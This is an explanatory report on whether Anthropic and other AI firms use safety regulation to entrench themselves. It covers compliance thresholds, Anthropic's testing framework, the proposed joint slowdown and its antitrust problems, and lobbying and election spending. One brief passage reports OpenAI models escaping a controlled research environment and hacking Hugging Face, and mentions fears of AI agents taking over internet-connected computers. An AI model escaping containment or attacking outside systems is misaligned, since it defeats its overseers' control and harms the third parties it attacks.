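In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules. He adds that if the government also suppressed open models, businesses would have to rent access from a company such as Anthropic. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic also has a financial motive for supporting regulation, because it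 needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. He also used the race argument, warning that China would not adopt the same constraints.

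Sacks and Baker both invest in technology companies, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules, so both sides of this dispute have money at stake.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

A safety rule that applies equally to every developer can still burden smaller companies more. If compliance costs $2 million a year regardless of a company's size, a company with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.01%.

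SB 53 avoids most of this problem with two thresholds. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the law applies to developers that have used, or started to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of the duties apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, which the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines to include companies under common control. A large group therefore can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

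| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0% |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the exemption, the heaviest burden on any company falls from 10% of revenue to 0.4%. The computing threshold excludes most small companies anyway. If Nvidia's H200 chips ran at 40% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, seven times the smallest company's annual revenue.

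The exemption works less well if compliance is expensive. Strong security against foreign spies, for example, could cost far more than $2 million. If the rules cost $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would again pay 10% of it, while one with $20 billion would pay 0.25%. The companies most likely to challenge the leaders have roughly $500 million in revenue, since a company with $20 million can rarely afford to train a frontier model. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

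The effect on competition also depends on which companies have to comply. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models. Rules for how people use AI would apply to these start-ups, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the failed SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives another reason to regulate developers. It models a company that creates a general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. Weak safety rules for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, perhaps because the creator leaves more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance, since each can rely on the other to do its part. These results come from a model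 with only one creator, so they do not cover competition between creators, which is what worries critics of Anthropic.

### What happened in other industries

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is the best-studied recent case of a technology rule that helped large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall change disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention.

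A second group of economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Some of these apps may have collected data their users would have preferred to keep private, so the loss may not have been entirely harmful. But the finding suggests that a broad rule can discourage newcomers even when no large company designed it to do so.

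These results support the charge that AI rules covering companies of all sizes protect the leading ones from competition. They are weaker evidence about a narrower law like SB 53, because the GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, with only minor exemptions for small ones.

Miller's comparison with generic drugs partly weakens his argument. Before 1984, the maker of a generic drug often had to repeat expensive trials that the original manufacturer had already done. Congress then kept the approval requirement but shortened the process to let competitors in. The maker now only has to show that its version works in the body in the same way as the original. Generics were about 19% of American prescriptions when the law changed and are now around 90%.

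In 2017, British regulators ordered the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with other authorised companies, and start-ups used the data to build new services. The United States helped small banks in 1933 by creating federal deposit insurance. Many large banks opposed it because it made a small-town bank as safe for ordinary savers as a famous one in New York. Independent testing of AI could similarly help an unknown developer win customers' trust. A company below the size threshold would miss this benefit unless it could volunteer for the tests.

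Kahn compares AI to the restaurant business in San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains probably find those rules easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than opening a frontier laboratory, and restaurants compete mostly with others nearby. AI would be a concentrated industry even without regulation because computing power is expensive, so the question is how much a rule would add to that concentration.

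### Anthropic's plan for aviation-style testing

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with compulsory tests and a government that could block unsafe models. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, particularly after Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. Anthropic (2026) published the details in a framework alongside the essay. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

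The framework covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial conditions exclude small companies, but the spending condition would cover a new company with rich investors and no sales, which is a more serious competitor for Anthropic than a ten-person start-up. Such a company could afford to comply, though, as even $50 million in compliance costs would be at most 5% of its research spending.

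Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a safety plan, a report on each major new model, and a wider risk report every six months. They would also tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic already does much of this, so obeying the law would cost its less careful rivals more. Economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs". But any company that adopts a good practice early and then asks for a law requiring it gains the same advantage, so the advantage does not show that the practice is useless.

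Each developer would first test its own models. Within six months of the law's passage, it would also have to bring in at least one independent evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review.

Amodei would accept either a government agency or licensed private organisations as evaluators. Clark and Hadfield proposed the private option in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), while Clark worked at OpenAI. They argued that public regulators move too slowly for AI and have too little money to invent better methods. In their scheme, governments set the goals and license private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them.

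A company that chooses its own regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to risky bonds. Anthropic's framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that officials could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. These would be good protections, but the framework presents them as possibilities, and a legislature could adopt the rest of the plan without them.

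In his essay, Amodei takes a firmer position on the power to block a model than Anthropic does in its framework, which gives lawmakers several options. Under one option, the agency could step in only if the developer had failed to publish the required documents, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own judgement of a model's danger, which would protect companies from officials with a grudge. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models the same month. But the option would also give great influence to an evaluator whom the developer may have chosen.

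Two other provisions are hard to explain as protection for an incumbent, because large companies usually ask for the opposite of both. Anthropic opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. It also says that obeying the federal rules should not make a company immune from lawsuits under state law.

OpenAI's plan from the same month is closer to what one would expect from an incumbent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws into federal law and then override the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. So two of the companies that regulators would oversee were offering Congress detailed drafts of the rules. After Anthropic and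 OpenAI signed testing agreements with the government in 2024, the AI Now Institute complained that officials were deferring to the industry's expertise.

Apart from the public, the main beneficiaries of Anthropic's plan would be small developers exempt from the rules, evaluators that gain paying customers, and large companies that already test thoroughly. The costs would fall on the largest companies, including Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. The plan might protect Anthropic from some large rivals, but it would do little to keep out small ones. No government has adopted the plan, so it is at most evidence of what Anthropic wants. Establishing regulatory capture would require an actual rule.

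### Would the rules get rid of open-weight models?

Amodei once told senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", and Miller quotes this remark as evidence that Amodei wants to ban his competitors. In August 2026 Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Anthropic's framework does not ban these models or treat them as a separate category.

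An open model could fail the framework's safety test where an equally capable closed model would pass. The test is whether a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe as the company has deployed it, with its safeguards in place. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend customers and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove many of its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy.

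Restricting an open model would be reasonable if the model really could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would also remove a cheap competitor to the leading companies. A rule's threshold gives some indication, though not proof, of which effect its supporters care about more. A limit that affects only models with proven dangerous abilities fits the safety explanation better than one that covers every capable open model.

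Such a rule would affect large companies first. Amazon, for example, could easily pay to test its open-weight model, Ergo. Small businesses would suffer indirectly if Amazon stopped publishing weights. Some would pay for closed American models, and others would switch to Chinese open ones such as Moonshot's Kimi. A strict rule for American developers might therefore help Moonshot as much as it helps Anthropic.

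Companies that favour openness also stand to gain from exemptions in AI rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation. The final law exempts much open-source software, but not high-risk systems. In California, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill SB 1047. Meta also calls its Llama models "open source", a label that many experts dispute but that could reduce the company's legal duties wherever a law favours open source. Academics and hobbyists with no product to protect wanted similar exemptions, so the companies' requests alone do not show why the EU agreed.

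### The call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Later that month employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, and Fortune (2026) noted its careful and slightly vague wording.

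By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed the objections that quickly followed, including regulatory capture, naivety about China, and the fact that the industry could in theory stop the work itself. Many signatories probably own shares in their employers, which makes it harder to predict what they would gain from a slowdown. It might preserve the leading companies' position, but it would also delay the more powerful products that justify their share prices.

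After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Some of his staff at OpenAI went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction and thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown.

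In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower AI progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved AI agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

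He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

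Amodei expected that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Investors could find this reassuring, but a cartel offers its members the same benefit.

Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed an approval process for new models. In his view, companies already have to be careful because customers can leave and injured people can sue under product liability law.

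Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing when the possible harm is very large. A company pays only after the damage is done, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Sacks also complained that an approval process would replace product liability, but Anthropic's framework would keep state liability law in force.

Dave Karpf, who studies the writing of technology executives, criticized the essay for trusting companies too much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, because Anthropic was still preparing to go public. He argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

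Karpf is most persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government sends them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who works in the same office for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluators earned as much as employees, the money would probably have to come from people invested in the company's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

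Amodei did ask governments to make the evaluators compulsory. A legal requirement would stop a company from sending its evaluators home, but it would not change the difference in pay. Karpf would prefer existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. He and Sacks disagree about almost everything else in AI policy, but both want to rely more on liability and less on rules that Anthropic helped write.

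### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harm. But courts automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look exactly like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

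Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and that an industry could not ask judges to decide otherwise. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

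The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Would competitors stop too? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Perhaps not | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Yes, if they keep to the contracts | Significant, because one company's failed test stops the others |
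| The companies sign an agreement with each other | Yes, if they can check compliance | High |
| A law requires them to stop | Yes, if the government enforces it | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make an agreement effective. They would also be the best evidence in court that an illegal agreement existed. Sacks told the two chief executives that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it", but the Sherman Act may forbid such an agreement.

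On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. They claim the agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the case relies on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, but do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

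The complaint contains no internal documents that show what the companies agreed, and talking about a slowdown is different from carrying one out. Anthropic also released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, after the suit began. But the case shows why a cautious lawyer might advise a company to avoid such talks altogether, since the companies would have to pay three times the damage if the consumers won.

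Economists describe cartels with the same prisoner's dilemma that people use to describe the AI race. Cartel members would all earn more if they all restricted output, but each can do better by cheating. Antitrust law deliberately keeps companies in that dilemma because customers benefit from the competition. People who want a joint slowdown think that competition over AI endangers everyone, including customers, so they want the government to let the companies cooperate. If they are right about the danger, a slowdown would probably serve the public, whatever the companies' motives.

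Companies that join a slowdown also can't make much money from it if outsiders continue. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so the leading laboratories could lose their lead if they paused for six months. They would need a way to hold outsiders back, such as strict limits on open-weight models or on chip sales to China. Amodei supports both pacing and tighter chip controls, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the combination would protect Anthropic more than either policy alone. But someone who sincerely feared that a less careful developer would take the lead during a pause would recommend the same combination.

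AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration responded that the companies want protection from competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to set limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are also hostile to large technology companies' power, call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

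A company can consistently ask for both a law and an exemption. If it thinks a slowdown is urgent, it might want the exemption because Congress could take years to pass a law. But a law lets officials decide when development must stop and when it can resume, while a broad exemption leaves those decisions to the companies.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that almost none of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common answer was that existing law would be adequate with some guidance from the government. For example, a group of companies could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. An earlier article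 in Lawfare had also suggested guidance that would place good-faith safety work under the rule of reason. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit.

### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use safety to escape regulation as well as to hinder competitors. They build on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how programmers write software to reduce the burden of obeying the law. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules. For instance, a developer can train a model on synthetic data from another AI and argue that laws on copyright and consent no longer apply. Others help shape future rules, and Yew and Judge put several kinds of AI safety work in this group.

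Their main example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But when a government proposes a binding law, the same companies point out that the science of testing is still young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research makes the voluntary system look more scientific, while governments put off the law until the research matures.

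They find a similar problem with alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. Some companies use one AI system to train or check another and say this needs little human involvement. That description can hide the many people who still do the work and make it harder to decide who is responsible when the system causes harm.

Yew and Judge collect examples of how companies describe their work and explain what effect the descriptions could have, but they do not show that the descriptions weakened a particular law. They also do not claim that the safety methods fail or that the people behind them are insincere. Both statements about testing could be true, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to write into law.

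Sacks fears that Anthropic will use safety to obtain rules that competitors cannot afford, which would be entry-barrier capture. Yew and Judge instead fear corrosive capture, in which companies use safety to keep binding rules away. A company could do both at different times, or ask for strict rules in public while its lobbyists weaken the details.

Anthropic's 2026 framework departs from the pattern that Yew and Judge describe. Anthropic still calls the science of evaluating AI young and admits that there is no mature group of independent evaluators, but it proposes requiring outside evaluation within six months of a law's passage, without waiting for the science to mature.

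## By what routes do companies influence AI policy, and what limits them?

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who see it closely. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence government and asked which mattered most for AI.

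| Route | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and other lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding that shapes what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only the flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
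| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendships with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |

The race argument is a form of agenda-setting. Staff at a philanthropic foundation said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulating AI so that the United States could win an arms race with China. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that the practice was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

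Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

These counts show how many experts considered a route important, not how much it changes policy. A think-tank researcher can easily notice a dinner for congressional staff but won't hear a chief executive's call to the president. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through referrals and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The experts also proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies harm the public. Few experts mentioned donations,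 but the interviews took place in early 2024, when the industry had no large super PAC.

Later researchers have relied more on public records. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about large international AI events and found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. Attempts to shape the debate were among the most common. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. This agrees with what the experts said about agenda-setting. But journalists can report a speech more easily than a private meeting, so this search was likely to find a lot of public argument. The count also doesn't show whether any attempt changed a law.

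### Lobbying

Lobbyists give officials arguments, draft wording and news of other offices' plans. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Companies must report their federal lobbying spending every three months.

| Company | 2025 | Reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million in the first quarter, $5.9 million in the third |
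| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million in the first quarter |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million in the first half |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | About $5 million in the first half |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | About $1.25 million in the second quarter |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million in the first half |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $2.2 million in the first half |

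Most of the 2025 figures appear in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and OpenAI's comes from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

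Developers of frontier models still spend little on lobbying compared with large technology companies, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026. By the second quarter, it was spending more than Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

The totals include every subject a company lobbies on, so much of Meta's spending may be unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. That is about 2% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* gives for all federal lobbying that year. But a quarter of all federal lobbyists, more than 3,500 people, worked on AI at least once in 2025,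 according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*.

Lobbying is also very cheap for these companies. Anthropic spent less on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than it took in every half hour at its August revenue rate. The most effective lobbying may hardly appear in the spending totals, because personal appeals cost almost nothing. Jensen Huang's appeals to Trump about chip sales probably mattered more than anything Nvidia's lobbyists did.

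Trade associations let companies lobby together. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 technology companies and their associations spent a combined $20 million, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). An association can make one large member's view look like an industry consensus. A company can also oppose a rule through its association while praising regulation in its own name. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

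Disclosure is the main limit on lobbying, but US disclosure forms do not require a company to say what it asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used Anthropic's reports to show that the company's lobbyists had worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and had met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The European Commission goes further and publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Campaigners used those records to calculate that industry accounted for 77% of the Commission's high-level meetings on AI in 2023.

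There is little evidence that disclosure reduces influence. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the American lobbying law was effective and strictly enforced, and another expected that publishing meetings would help a little, but most doubted that transparency was enough. Spending on AI lobbying has grown rapidly under existing disclosure rules, so disclosure doesn't discourage companies from lobbying. It might still make officials more careful about what they agree to, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

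### Elections

The industry's political spending grew after Trump won the 2024 election. His inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, including $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Sam Altman. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that such gifts produced clear policy benefits. But Trump had already promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so the donors may have gained access more than changes in policy.

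Companies and investors then turned to Congress, using super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million, and its stated aims included opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spends heavily against unfriendly candidates and rewards friendly ones in both parties.

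Campaign advertisements funded by AI super PACs don't have to mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, another advertisement promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The method depends on politicians knowing who paid for the advertisements and why, even if voters don't.

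| Group | Main sources of money | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for light federal rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Lost three competitive races and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
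| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, against the industry's political power | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Supporters of regulation outspent its opponents. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) attributes $44.4 million to groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million to the Leading the Future side, for a total of $72.3 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Either total is only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026).

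A large share of the money supporting AI regulation came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a nonprofit connected with Public First. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The restriction may achieve less than it appears to, because a group that receives money for other work can spend more of its existing funds on campaigns.

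Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one to influence California policy and one to support friendly candidates for state office. Totals for congressional races don't include this spending, although states have passed most of the AI safety rules that companies dislike.

The biggest contest was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side clearly got what it wanted. Bores later said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

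Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Its largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

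These results are weak evidence that voters punished the industry. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans, as were nearly all the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed. Public First backed candidates from both parties for the same cause, and their results depended mostly on their party. In Florida's 25th district, it spent $857,000 on a Republican, who lost to a Democrat on whom Leading the Future had spent $260,000.

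Although Hiscott and Hendrycks write for an organisation that campaigns for AI safety, their *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption and the cost of living. The results of local votes on data centres were clearer, with voters rejecting the industry's position in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

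A super PAC's own success rate can be misleading if it mostly backs favourites. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

A super PAC could lose elections and still influence laws if politicians feared becoming its next target. There is little evidence for this. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials had read Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as a warning against any AI regulation. Yet members of Congress were proposing stricter AI bills in late 2026 than they had before Leading the Future existed.

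Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a company that hides the money's source. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept investigation which found that the Leading the Future network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules. Nonprofits can also spend on politics without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the rule that super PACs act independently of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited spending.

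Disclosure may have had more effect in elections than in lobbying. Andrews could attack her opponent's backers because voters could find out who they were. By late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. The networks may also have been saving money for 2028.

### Officials with ties to the industry

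Some officials have worked for AI companies or invested in them, and others may hope to work for them later. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became a White House adviser. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance worked for an investment firm founded by Peter Thiel, who also co-founded Palantir and gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

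David Sacks had the most obvious conflict of interest. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances. To comply, they can sell the investment that creates the conflict, stay out of the decision, or get a waiver if the government judges the interest too small to affect their work. Sacks and his investment firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency, and the White House gave him waivers in 2025 for cryptocurrency and AI. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict false and said he had followed the rules.

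Sacks's holdings don't show that he gave advice he did not believe. He made similar arguments after leaving the government, though he still had investments then. Recusal would have been nearly impossible for him. An official who owns shares in one company can stay out of decisions that affect it, but an AI adviser who stayed out of every decision that affected AI companies would have had almost nothing to do. A government considering an adviser with such investments can require the adviser to sell all of them, choose someone else or accept the conflict of interest.

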